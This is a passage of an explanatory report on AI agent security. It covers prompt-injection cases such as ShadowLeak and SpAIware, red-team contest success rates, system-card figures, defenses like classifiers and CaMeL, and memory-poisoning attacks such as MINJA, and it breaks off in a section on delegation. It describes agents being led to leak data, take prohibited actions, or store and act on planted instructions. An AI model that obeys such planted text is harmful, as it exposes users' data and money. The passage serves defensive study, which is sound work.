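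Researchers found a related flaw, ShadowLeak, in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when it was connected to Gmail. Hidden text in an email contained instructions for the agent to find sensitive information in the inbox, put it in a web address and visit that address. The attack worked every time in repeated controlled tests. The request came from OpenAI's servers, whereas in EchoLeak the employee's own software made the first request. A company that monitored its employees' computers and browsers might therefore have had no record of the ShadowLeak theft.

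### Measured success rates

The *attack success rate* is the share of attack attempts in a test that achieve the attacker's goal. The figure depends on how skilled the attackers are, how often they may try, and what the testers count as one attempt.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a contest that ran from March 8 to April 6, 2025, on the security company Gray Swan's platform. The UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers sponsored it. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking 22 models in 44 simulated deployments. Each agent had mock tools and an explicit policy. Participants could argue with the agent in chat or plant instructions in data that it would read. An attack succeeded if the agent broke its policy in the way the scenario specified, for instance by disclosing another patient's medical records. Automated judges ruled first, and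 participants could appeal to human experts.

Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded, or about 3.4%. The contest's overall attack success rate was higher, at 12.7%, only because the organizers divided the successes by the number of user sessions, and one session could include several attempts.

| Type of violation | Direct attack in chat | Planted instructions |
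|---|---|---|
| Leaking confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Producing prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Taking a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All types | 5.7% | 27.1% |

Planted instructions succeeded far more often than direct ones, and the gap was widest for prohibited actions. But the participants chose their own methods and targets, so part of the gap may come from differences in the scenarios or the attackers.

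The organizers then selected 4,700 attacks from the contest and replayed them against 19 models. With one try, the attacks produced 20 to 60% of the targeted violations, depending on the model, and with ten tries, most models came close to 100%. An attacker who didn't already have a collection of proven attacks would do worse. But attacks are easy to reuse. The collection also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which were not in the contest. A single template, with only the harmful request changed, caused violations in 58% of the behaviors tested on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B. More capable models were not consistently harder to attack, and giving models more time to reason had little clear effect.

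AI developers now publish injection results in *system cards*, the safety test reports that accompany new models. Recent attack success rates are much lower than earlier ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of attacks that used planted instructions from OpenAI's automated attacker, compared with 96.23% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The attack success rate therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%.

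OpenAI also used an outside test, a set of 1,810 attacks that Gray Swan selected from its contests in early 2026. The attacks cover coding, computer use and other tools, and try to make the agent steal or destroy data, compromise a system, or move money without authorization. GPT-6 Astra scored 8.5%, which is the estimated chance that at least one attack succeeds within 15 attempts on a given harmful behavior, averaged over all the behaviors.

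*Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Gray Swan benchmark results from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. A single prompt injection attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time, down from 0.5% for the previous version, Opus 4.8. The Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public comparison that Gray Swan (2026) launched in December, has independent results for Google's latest models. The table gives the chance of at least one success within 15 attempts.

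| Who reported the result | Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Anthropic | Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| Anthropic | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |
| Gray Swan | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 2.3% |
| Gray Swan | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 2.5% |
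| Gray Swan | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Nvidia) | 94.3% |

GPT-5.6 Sol appears twice, with 20.0% in Anthropic's results and 27.0% in OpenAI's. The two companies evidently didn't run the same test under the same conditions, so these figures aren't a sound basis for ranking Opus 5 against GPT-6 Astra. Comparisons within each company's results are more reliable. The Gray Swan figures come from iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which also reports that Anthropic's models came close behind Google's and that open-weight models were generally more vulnerable than closed ones.

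Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. It says it funds its public evaluations itself and keeps full editorial control. It developed 12 of the tracker's benchmarks with Nvidia, and an Nvidia model still came last on prompt injection, which is mildly reassuring. The figures will date quickly. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* in November 2026, and thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* reviews a newer Anthropic card.

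A model's resistance to attack can also vary widely between settings. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through a graphical interface with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt, as VentureBeat reported. A company deploying an agent should therefore look for results from the setting closest to its own. A support agent that reads tickets and calls a database doesn't closely resemble either of these settings.

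### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails once can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances of another, the probability that all *n* of them fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is then:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With a 1% success rate and 100 attempts, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

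| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 0.2% | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

Opening another support ticket takes almost no effort, and a program can write a thousand of them. A company can lower *n* by limiting how many tickets one customer may open or requiring a verified account. It can also watch for failed attempts, but a hundred strange tickets might go unnoticed if nobody reads them.

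Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate the risk. In Gray Swan's test, a single strong attack on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If attempts were independent, at least one would succeed in about 38% of cases after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The measured rates were 33.6% after ten, close to the formula's estimate, and 63% after 100, far below it.

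This is probably because the published rate is an average over scenarios of very different difficulty. Suppose a model always gives in to attacks in one scenario out of 100 and never in the other 99. Its average rate for a single attempt is 1%. After 100 attempts it is still 1%, because repeating an attack doesn't change the outcome in any scenario. The formula would give 63%. If a company's deployment resembles one of the 99 safe scenarios, repeated attacks will keep failing, but if it resembles the other one, the first attack will succeed. The company can't tell from the average which case applies.

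Attackers who learn from their failures, by contrast, raise the rate. Contestants on Gray Swan's platform received feedback as they worked and could revise each attempt based on the last. If revision helps, the tenth attempt is more likely to succeed than the first, and a calculation based on the first will be too low.

Failures can also occur together across companies. Many support agents run on the same few models, and attacks that worked on one model in a contest often worked on others, especially those from the same developer. An attacker might send a new attack with a 0.2% success rate to 1,000 companies that use one model. If the failures were independent, each such attack would breach about two companies. If all 1,000 agents always reacted the same way, one attack in 500 would breach every company and the rest would breach none. The average is two breaches per attack in both cases,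 but an insurer or a regulator would have good reason to fear the second more.

### Training and filters

The large improvement in recent models appears to come mostly from training. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that OpenAI built by rewarding a model for finding successful attacks. OpenAI then trains its other models to resist the attacker's instructions while still completing legitimate tasks. OpenAI says its latest models have nearly saturated the robustness tests that developers commonly used, so it needs stronger attackers to find the remaining weaknesses.

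Training makes a model less likely to follow planted instructions, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will resist any particular text. The internal figure of 0.21% may also understate the risk, because OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra with GPT-Red's approach and then tested it with GPT-Red's automated attacks. A model could do well on that test partly because it has learned the patterns in those attacks. The 8.5% on Gray Swan's attacks is a better guide to how the model would handle an unfamiliar attacker, because those attacks come from an outside source. That figure should be higher in any case, though, because it covers 15 attempts.

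Developers also put protections around the model. An *input classifier* is a separate program, often a smaller language model, that blocks incoming text if it looks like an attack. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes Microsoft's classifier, Prompt Shields, which also marks untrusted text so the model can recognize it, a technique called spotlighting. Such protections can help a great deal. VentureBeat reported that attackers hijacked a browser agent running Claude Opus 4.8 in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. In the graphical-interface test of Opus 4.6, however, safeguards only reduced the attack success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%.

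A classifier can stop only the attacks it recognizes. EchoLeak got past Microsoft's classifier because the email looked like normal business correspondence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that attackers who adapt to a defense can get past filters that seemed effective against fixed sets of attacks. Because the company has to choose its filter in advance, an attacker can test different wordings until one passes.

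Support tickets are particularly hard to filter. A customer might write, "Please cancel my order and send the invoice to my new address." An agent should usually follow this instruction, but the same sentence is an attack if the order belongs to someone else. Because the wording is identical, a classifier that blocked the fraudulent request would also block the honest one. The company has to check whether the sender is entitled to what they ask for, which ordinary software can do by comparing the sender's verified identity with the owner of the order.

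### Designs that limit what untrusted text can do

Another group of defenses assumes that some injections will fool the model and restricts the consequences. They rely on *information-flow control*, in which software keeps track of where each piece of data came from and limits where it may go. Microsoft's FIDES is one such design. CaMeL, from 2025, is another. It works roughly as follows, with the support agent as the example:

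1. A planning model reads only trusted instructions. Here these come from the company, for example: look up the sender's latest order and reply with its delivery date. The planning model doesn't see the ticket.
2. The planning model writes the whole task as a short program in a restricted form of the Python programming language. The program fixes which tools the agent will use and in what order.
3. Conventional software, called an interpreter, runs the program one line at a time and makes the tool calls.
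4. When the program needs a fact from the ticket, such as an order number, a second model reads the ticket and returns that fact. This model has no tools, so an instruction in the ticket can't make it send or delete anything.
5. The interpreter labels each value with its origin. An order number from the ticket keeps the label "from the ticket", and so does anything the program works out from it.
6. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the company's rules. One rule might allow order details to go only to the email address on the account. If the ticket has led the program to someone else's order, the reply fails this check and the interpreter stops it.

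Suppose an attacker writes a ticket telling the agent to export the customer database. The planning model never reads the ticket, and the program contains no export step. The second model may be completely fooled, but it can only return a bad value, so the ticket can't add a tool call to the plan. Repeated attempts can't add one either, because the protection doesn't depend on how often an attack fools the second model.

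The guarantee is limited because the ticket can still supply a false order number or mislead the model that summarizes the complaint. The outcome therefore depends on whether the company has written the right rules. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares CaMeL with a *sandbox*, which restricts what a program can reach on a computer or network. If a sandbox permits email, an injected instruction can still email out sensitive data. CaMeL's rules can allow email in general but block a particular message because of the data it contains.

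The interpreter also has to work correctly. *Operationalizing CaMeL* points out that it is hard to prove where information can flow in a Python program, because the program can change the types of its data as it runs, jump to another part of the code after an error, and inspect or alter itself. The paper instead recommends a purpose-built language with simple conditions and loops that always end.

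CaMeL improves security but prevents the agent from completing some tasks. It suits work whose steps can be set out in advance, such as looking up an order and reporting its delivery date. It does badly when the next step depends on something the agent has yet to read. Much customer support is like this, since only the ticket says what the customer wants. The company could write a fixed program for each of a few categories of ticket and have the second model sort tickets into those categories. An attacker could then influence which program runs but could not create a new one. Unusual tickets that fit no category would go to a person. The rules would also block some legitimate requests, such as one from a customer who has lost access to the email address on the account.

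A company can use CaMeL's idea without adopting the whole system. It could let the agent read tickets but have conventional software fill in the recipient of every reply and the account for every lookup, taking both from the login of the person who opened the ticket. The model would still write the message, so a successful injection could make the message rude or wrong, but it could not fetch another customer's address.

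### Falling rates and wider deployment

The case for relaxing is fairly strong. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks on Opus 5 succeeded across 129 browser-agent test scenarios. On OpenAI's internal test, the attack success rate fell by a factor of 18 in one generation of models. Companies already let employees open email knowing that some will fall for fraud, because email is worth more than it costs. If the severity of each failure stays the same, some deployments that were too risky last year become reasonable.

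Suppose the support agent receives 1,000 injection attempts a year and each success costs the company $500. At a 3.77% success rate, about 38 attempts succeed and the company loses around $19,000. At 0.21%, about two succeed and the company loses about $1,000, which it could reasonably choose to accept.

But companies don't hold severity constant, because they give a more reliable agent more to do. If the company responds to the lower success rate by letting the agent open every customer's records, and a successful attack then costs $50,000, the expected loss is about $105,000 a year, over five times what it was with the weaker model. Version B of the support agent is the kind of deployment a company is tempted to build when attacks succeed less often.

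The test results are also weaker evidence than they look. Even if 2.3% of all possible browser scenarios were vulnerable, a random sample of 129 would include none of them about one time in 20. The scenarios also weren't chosen at random. The testers wrote them with known attacks in mind, and attackers will look for what the tests left out. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, warned in December that attackers increasingly use long, code-like passages that models mistake for real instructions. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that developers may never fully solve prompt injection. The 94.3% for Nvidia's model suggests that a company hosting an open-weight model may get little of the improvement.

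The lower rates justify using agents for more tasks where a mistake does little harm and the company can reverse it, such as answering questions about delivery times, but they are a poor reason to let an agent do things that the company could not tolerate even once. Those actions need a limit that still applies when an attack on the model succeeds, such as a fixed recipient for each reply or a rule about where account data may go.

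## Persistent memory

An agent without long-term memory forgets a hostile ticket when the session ends. Version B of the support agent keeps notes, so a sentence it read in March can change a reply it writes in April. *Memory poisoning* means getting false or malicious content stored in those notes.

### What an agent stores

Developers use the word "memory" for several things:

- Saved user facts are short statements about a person, such as a preferred language or a standing request to cite sources. Microsoft (2026) describes Copilot's memory this way, and users can open the list and edit it.
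- Session summaries are condensed records that the agent writes when its context window fills up or a session ends.
- Instruction files contain procedures that the agent loads for a certain kind of task. Some agents write new ones themselves after finishing a job.
- Searchable stores of past cases hold earlier requests and how the agent handled them. The agent consults similar cases as examples.

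An attacker gains most by tampering with the instruction files. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) points out that a stored procedure directly controls what the agent does, while a stored fact only informs its reasoning. A false note about one customer might spoil the agent's replies to that customer, but a false refund procedure could affect every refund.

Memory causes harm only if the agent saves something bad and later retrieves it. Dash and colleagues identify four ways the agent comes to save such text. The text may tell the agent to remember something. The developer may have given the agent a standing instruction, often vague, to save whatever seems important. The agent may summarize a long session, or it may turn a completed task into a procedure. An attacker needs an explicit command only for the first. An agent with a standing instruction will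 also save a false statement that looks useful, and an agent writing a summary tends to keep a claim that appears several times, because repetition makes it look important.

The software can load a small memory, such as a short list of facts, into every session, but it has to search a store with thousands of entries.

### Similarity search

The usual method relies on an *embedding model*, which turns a piece of text into a long list of numbers called a vector. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The software compares the new request with each stored entry by *cosine similarity*:

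cos(q, e) = (q · e) ÷ (‖q‖ × ‖e‖)

Here q is the vector of the request and e is the vector of the entry. To get q · e, the software multiplies each number in q by the number in the same position in e and adds up the results. ‖q‖ is the length of q, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. A result of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles, which counts as no similarity. The software then adds the k entries with the highest scores, called the *top k*, to the context window.

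Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose a new ticket has the vector (3, 4), a note about refunds has (4, 3), and a note about passwords has (5, 0). All three have length 5, so the refund note scores (12 + 12) ÷ 25 = 0.96 and the password note scores 15 ÷ 25 = 0.6. If k is 1, the agent sees only the refund note.

The score measures how closely the subjects match, not whether the text is true, so a false note about refunds can rank as high as a correct one. An attacker who can guess what people will ask can also word the text to rank well. In *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026), the simulated attacker used software to rewrite an email until it scored as similar enough to common office requests. The attacker didn't need access to the victim's memory and used a different embedding model from the victim's.

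### Delay and lost origin

Suppose a ticket mentions in passing that the company no longer asks customers to return faulty goods before a refund. The agent answers the ticket correctly and, at the end of the session, saves a summary that includes the line "Refunds no longer require a return." Three weeks later, another customer asks for a refund, the software retrieves the note, and the agent pays the refund without asking for the goods.

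A reviewer would have found nothing wrong with Monday's reply and no hostile text in the later ticket, which came from an honest customer. A safeguard that checks each session separately won't detect the connection between them.

The agent also left out the scource of the claim when it wrote the note, so a claim that appeared under the customer's name in the ticket reads like company policy in memory. According to Dash and colleagues, current systems have no robust way to track where a stored entry came from, and agents treat retrieved entries as trusted knowledge. Telling the model to record its sources doesn't reliably fix this, because a model can't always identify which text in its context window a statement came from.

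### How many sessions one entry reaches

Suppose Version B handles 50 sessions a day, the software retrieves a poisoned entry in 10% of them, and the company finds and deletes the entry after 30 days. The entry then reaches about

50 × 30 × 0.10 = 150 sessions.

An injection that ends with its session reaches only that session. Even if only one attempt in 100 gets into memory, attempts reach an average of 1.5 sessions each, more than ordinary injections would reach if they worked every time.

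An agent doesn't always act on a planted instruction it retrieves. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in agents that used one of five memory systems. With four of the systems, the agent carried out the instruction in just under a quarter of the later sessions that retrieved it. At that rate, about 35 of the 150 sessions would be harmful. The total also rises in proportion to how long the entry stays in memory. If the company finds it after three days, the entry reaches only 15 sessions, and perhaps three or four of those go wrong.

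### Early attacks

The first experiments gave the attacker a lot of help. In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) assumed that the attacker could write directly into the agent's memory or document collection. They added malicious examples that the search would return whenever a request contained a certain trigger phrase, so the attacker also needed a way to get that phrase into someone's request. They tested a driving agent, a question-answering agent and a medical-records agent, and poisoned fewer than one entry in 1,000. The search returned the malicious examples 82% of the time, and the whole attack worked 63% of the time. (The abstract gives an average attack success rate above 80%, which seems closer to the retrieval figure.) Requests without the trigger worked almost as well as before.

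*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack, MINJA, that removes both requirements. The attacker needs only an ordinary account on an agent whose users share one memory. To attack a medical-records agent, the attacker asks normal questions about one patient but adds a false claim that the patient's data has moved to another patient's file. The agent uses the claim in its reasoning, and the software stores the exchange as a past case. Over several queries, the attacker shortens the claim until the stored question looks normal and only the agent's reasoning is wrong. When a doctor later asks about the first patient, the memory search returns these cases as examples, and the agent looks up the second patient instead.

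Across three kinds of agent, the attack created the intended malicious record in 98.2% of attempts, and the agents produced the attacker's reasoning in response to 76.8% of later questions about the target. The second rate ranged from 57% when the attack swapped patients to 98.9% when it steered a shopping agent to a different product.

### Memories that already hold legitimate entries

In those tests, the memory started empty or with four entries. A company's agent might have thousands, and some of them could rank above the poisoned entries and keep them out of the top k.

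Dong and colleagues tried this by adding 25 to 100 queries from other users. With patient records, the success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% as the number of legitimate queries rose. With the shopping agent, it fell only from 98.9% to 97.8%.

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, found a much larger drop with only six legitimate entries. The attack's success rate fell from 62% to under 7% on GPT-4o-mini and from 53% to zero on a small Llama model. When they raised the number of retrieved entries from three to ten, the rate rose again to 38% and 27%, respectively.

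The difference probably comes from what the legitimate entries were about. Two of the six concerned the targeted patient, while the other users' queries in the MINJA tests never mentioned the target. Legitimate entries seem to protect an agent only where they cover the same subject as the poisoned one. If so, a support agent would be fairly safe with a customer who has a long ticket history and much less safe with a new customer or product.

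Sunil and colleagues conclude that the attack would be very hard in a hospital system with millions of records. That goes well beyond their evidence, which covers one pair of patients. Their search also compared texts letter by letter instead of by meaning, which made it less likely to find a poisoned question that names a second patient.

Yang and colleagues ran the broadest test. They appended one malicious instruction to a single tool result, then let an agent running GPT-5.6 Luna continue with a series of ordinary tasks in areas such as banking and travel. They also used another model to tailor the attack's wording to each memory system. In a separate test, they first filled the memory with about 50 sessions of harmless conversation. The table gives the share of later tasks in which the agent carried out the planted instruction.

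| Memory system | What it stores | Plain attack | Tuned attack | Memory already full of other sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 21.0% | 44.0% | 4.7% |
| Graphiti | A network of facts | 7.8% | 9.3% | 1.5% |
| Letta | A core memory plus an archive | 15.3% | 46.3% | 0.0% |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 7.9% | 21.0% | 2.6% |
| Memora | Facts linked to full records | 20.4% | 29.8% | 5.3% |

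The last column isn't directly comparable with the others because those tasks also switched between areas, which by itself weakens an attack. But on the same mixed tasks, attacks were less effective against every system with the earlier conversations than without them. Letta changed the most, apparently because the earlier sessions kept the planted text out of the core memory that it loads every time.

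A low rate of misbehavior per task can still add up over many tasks. With Memora, the agent misbehaved in 5.3% of later tasks, but at least once in 45% of the runs, which averaged about 22 tasks each. A support agent that handles 50 tickets a day would handle that many in less than half a day.

Torres and colleagues report higher figures. They gave five agents a simulated working week of emails, meetings and changed deadlines, then sent each a misleading email or calendar invitation. In their main example, the email claims that a colleague has a new address. Across 16 scenarios and four models, the agents stored the attacker's content about 98% of the time, and the average activation rate was about 60%. These results don't contradict Yang's, because Torres and colleagues followed each attack with the request it targeted, whereas Yang and colleagues counted every later task, including many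 unrelated to the planted text. The 60% is therefore closer to the risk when a targeted request arrives than to the risk on a random ticket, which the single-digit rates better reflect.

Agents that store less are harder to poison, though perhaps not by much. Mem0, which extracts facts instead of saving whole sessions, stored the plain attack in 61% of Yang's runs, compared with 98% or more for the other systems. Tuning the attack's wording raised Mem0's rate to 77%. *MemPoison* (2026) describes an attack designed to survive selective storage and reports success rates of up to 95%. Dash and colleagues tested two complete agent systems, OpenClaw and HERMES, and found that on average about 50% of attacks got the attacker's instruction or a paraphrase of it into memory. Agents that wrote and read memory more readily were easier to exploit.

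### Cases in real products

In 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a web page could plant lasting spyware in ChatGPT. He describes the attack in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. When the user asked ChatGPT to read the page, hidden text made it save a memory containing instructions to attach the conversation to the address of an invisible image on the attacker's server, a method similar to EchoLeak's. Because ChatGPT loaded the memory into every new chat, it kept sending out the user's messages and its own replies.

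Rehberger reported in May 2024 that attackers could plant false memories, and OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security issue. He sent a full demonstration of the theft in June, and OpenAI fixed the Mac app in September. The fix stopped the theft by blocking the images, but at the time of his post, a web page could still make ChatGPT save whatever the attacker wanted to its memory.

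Saved memories are also valuable to attackers. Tenable's *HackedGPT* describes seven flaws and attack techniques in ChatGPT that could let an attacker extract private information from a user's memories. An injection that can read memory may expose facts from months of earlier conversations as well as the current one.

So far, the people caught planting memories on a large scale have been marketers. Microsoft examined 60 days of links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, that tried to plant recommendations. The companies were real businesses in fields including finance, health and law, and one sold security products. Most of the prompts were behind a "Summarize with AI" button. Clicking it opened the user's own assistant with a prefilled request to provide a summary and remember the company as a trusted source. Free software lets any website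 owner add such a button.

Microsoft doesn't report how many of these attempts succeeded. It found that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases it could no longer reproduce behavior reported in Copilot. The findings are still good evidence of motive. A company gains something every time an assistant recommends it, so it has a reason to keep trying, and the user may never notice a slightly biased answer.

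### Shared memory and honest mistakes

MINJA works because the agent uses one user's case as an example when it answers another user. Shared memory is common because users can benefit from each other's work. Clinicians, for instance, benefit from questions that their colleagues have already worked out. But a similarity search doesn't check who owns an entry. Suppose two customers of the support company both report a parcel that arrived wet. Their tickets have similar vectors, so the agent may retrieve the first customer's case, including a name and address, while it writes to the second. If it copies any of those details into the reply, it leaks personal data without any attacker. Dong and colleagues measured only corrupted answers, so their figures don't show how often this kind of leak happens.

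Agents can also store their own mistakes and later rely on them. The agents in the MINJA experiments show how easily this could happen. The shopping agent saved only successful purchases, because a user can tell whether the right item arrived. The medical and question-answering agents saved everything unchecked because their users couldn't easily judge the answers, although these were the examples that most needed checking.

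Some agents revise their own procedures, which can make an error harder to remove. Dash and colleagues explain that such an agent treats any step that ran without an error message as validated and builds later revisions around it. They are writing about attackers, but the agent's own mistakes would persist in the same way. For example, an agent that once skipped an identity check and still completed a refund could save the shortcut as its standard method.

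Even a low error rate can matter when an agent saves its mistakes. If the support agent handles 50 tickets a day, misreads one in 100 and saves each error, it adds a false note every two days on average. With no expiry, about 180 would accumulate in a year, and a filter that looks for malicious text would pass all of them.

### Approving what the agent writes

A person could approve every new entry. If Version B writes two notes in each of its 50 daily sessions and a reviewer spends half a minute on each note, the job takes 50 minutes a day, which is manageable. At 5,000 sessions a day it takes more than 80 hours, and the company would again have the staffing problem that made it want Version B. Half a minute is also too short to find out whether a plausible note is true. A more realistic rule would require approval only for notes that affect more than one customer, such as policies and procedures.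 The agent would learn these more slowly, but there should be few of them.

A model can approve entries instead. Sunil and colleagues built a filter that gave every candidate entry a trust score and tested it with two models under attack. With GPT-4o-mini, the filter rejected all 23 candidates, so nothing poisoned was stored, but the agent had no memory. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 entries with a perfect score, and 54 of them were poisoned. Gemini gave high scores to well-phrased false entries, so a high score was little evidence that an entry was safe.

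Dong and colleagues had similar trouble when they asked GPT-4o to flag malicious queries. A prompt written for the patient-swapping attack caught 131 of 135 attacks on patient records but none of the 135 on the shopping agent. A general prompt caught 123 of the patient attacks but also flagged 34 of 50 legitimate queries, so a hospital that used it would lose most of the memory it wanted to protect.

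Torres and colleagues propose a more structured filter, AM-Sentry, with three levels of strictness. At the middle level, a model scores each candidate from 0 to 1 on four things, and ordinary software combines the scores:

- usefulness = 0.6 × future use + 0.4 × reliability, which must be above 0.4
- vulnerability = type × (1 − origin), which must be below 0.6

The type score is 1 for an instruction, 0.7 for a workflow, 0.5 for a preference, 0.1 for contact information and 0 for a fact. The origin score is 1 for the user, 0.8 for a colleague, 0.5 for a client and 0.2 for an untrusted email. An instruction in an untrusted email has a vulnerability of 1 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.8, so the software rejects it. The same instruction from a client scores 0.5 and passes, which would be a serious gap for an agent whose clients are strangers. A false change of address counts as contact information, so its vulnerability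 is only 0.08 even in an untrusted email.

The strictest level handles that case better because it checks whether an entry could redirect messages or leak information, and rejects it if so. AM-Sentry can also screen entries again when the agent retrieves them, and drop instructions or unverifiable claims from outsiders. Torres and colleagues report that the filter greatly reduced the success of their own attack with little loss of usefulness. An attacker who designs text to pass the filter might do better, as attackers have done with filters for ordinary injections. The screening also adds at least one model call whenever the agent stores or retrieves something.

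### Recording where an entry came from

When the agent writes a memory entry, ordinary software can label it with the tickets, documents and tool results that were in the context window at the time, so the model doesn't have to keep track of its sources. If the agent later rewrites or combines entries, the new entry should inherit the least trusted of their labels, much as CaMeL's labels follow data through a program.

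With the label, a company can apply a rule such as "never take refund policy from a note based on a ticket", which would have stopped the false refund note. But nearly everything a support agent learns comes from tickets, so excluding all notes with that label would leave the agent with little memory. The rule has to depend on how the note is used. A note based on a ticket might be good enough for choosing a friendly greeting, but never for deciding where to send money.

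A memory's origin also doesn't show whether it is true, and the origin label can be misleading. When someone clicks a "Summarize with AI" button, the assistant receives the planted request as the user's own message, so a system that trusts users most would give the request its highest rating.

### Separate memories

The company can keep each customer's notes separate and have the software search only the logged-in customer's notes. This stops one customer's address from appearing in another's reply. It also stops MINJA unless the attacker takes over the victim's account. Dong and colleagues note this exception, but taking over an account is much harder than typing a question.

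Keeping each person's memory separate doesn't help when the attacker is the customer. Someone could write in a ticket that a manager has promised them free replacements, wait for the agent to save it, and claim one the next month. It also doesn't protect a personal assistant that reads its owner's email, because the attacker's message goes into the owner's own memory.

The drawback is that the agent stops learning across customers. If it worked out how to fix a faulty router for one customer, it would have to work it out again for the next. The company could keep a second store of general solutions, separated by level of trust, and let only staff add to it after removing personal details. The agent could read from that store on every ticket. Someone would have to maintain it, and new solutions would arrive days late.

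### Expiry

Automatic deletion limits how long a bad entry can do damage, even if nobody detects it. If notes expire after seven days, the entry in the earlier example reaches 35 sessions instead of 150. Expiry also limits the damage from honest mistakes and outdated facts.

Expiry helps least against a patient attacker, who can plant an entry just before the victim's request or plant it again, as Dong and colleagues note. In Yang's tests, the planted instruction had its greatest effect in the first ten tasks with four of the five systems, and a busy agent finishes ten tasks long before any reasonable expiry date. Expiry can also fail if the agent copies an old entry into a new one without keeping the original date.

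If memory entries expire quickly, an agent forgets that a customer is deaf and prefers email, or that a fault returned after an earlier repair. Quick expiry also removes the legitimate entries that crowd out poisoned ones, which leaves the memory closer to the nearly empty state in which attacks worked best. It would help to keep facts that a customer has confirmed for a long time and anything the agent inferred for a short time.

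### Review and rollback

Microsoft and Rehberger both advise users to review their saved memories and delete anything suspicious. That is good advice for a list of 30 facts, but it won't work for a store of 10,000 past cases, where a poisoned entry may look like all the others. Dong and colleagues found that the vectors of malicious and legitimate records were too intermingled for a simple filter to separate.

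An alternative is to work backwards from the harm. *MemAudit* (2026) proposes a method for finding which stored entries caused an agent's misbehavior. A company can make this easier by logging which entries each session retrieved. Once it finds the false refund note, it can list the 150 sessions that retrieved the note and check those refunds. But somebody has to notice a bad refund first, and with an unattended agent that could take weeks.

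Deleting the original entry may not be enough, because an agent that acts on a poisoned note can save a record of what it did that contains the same instruction. In Yang and colleagues' tests of tuned attacks, 37 to 63% of the sessions that retrieved poisoned text retrieved at least one such later copy, depending on the memory system. The company would have to trace the copies or restore the whole memory to a date before the attack. Going back 30 days would delete the notes from 1,500 sessions, nearly all of them legitimate. Neither method recovers money or data that has already gone out.

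The company can avoid some of this by not storing facts in the agent's memory that it already keeps elsewhere. Sunil and colleagues suggest checking any claim that redirects one record to another against a database that the agent can't change. The support agent would look up the refund policy, the customer's address and the state of an order every time, rather than rely on a note. Each lookup adds a little time. The agent's memory would then hold mainly preferences and the history of past conversations. A false entry there could still make a reply unhelpful, but it couldn't change where a refund goes.

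## Delegation from one agent to another

Delegation carries a planted sentence from one agent to another, much as long-term memory carries it from one session to the next. The second agent often has permissions that the first lacks. Version B of the support agent might direct three sub-agents. A reader opens tickets and any web pages they link to, an account agent looks up customers, and a refund agent pays them. Only the reader sees strangers' text directly, but the refund agent acts on what the reader reports.

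### What passes along a chain

Companies usually connect agents in one of these ways, or in a mixture of them:

- An *orchestrator* directs sub-agents and assembles their results. The sub-agents normally don't talk to each other.
- In a *pipeline*, each agent passes its output to the next in a fixed order.
- *Peers* exchange messages directly and may debate until they agree.

A *delegation chain* is the sequence from the person who made a request, through one or more agents, to the service that carries it out. Instructions and authority pass along it, but they can come from different people. Suppose a member of staff asks Version B to clear the day's refund requests, and the orchestrator tells the refund agent to refund order 5512. The authority to issue the refund comes from the member of staff. The order number may have come from the company's database or from a stranger's ticket, and the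 refund agent can't tell which.

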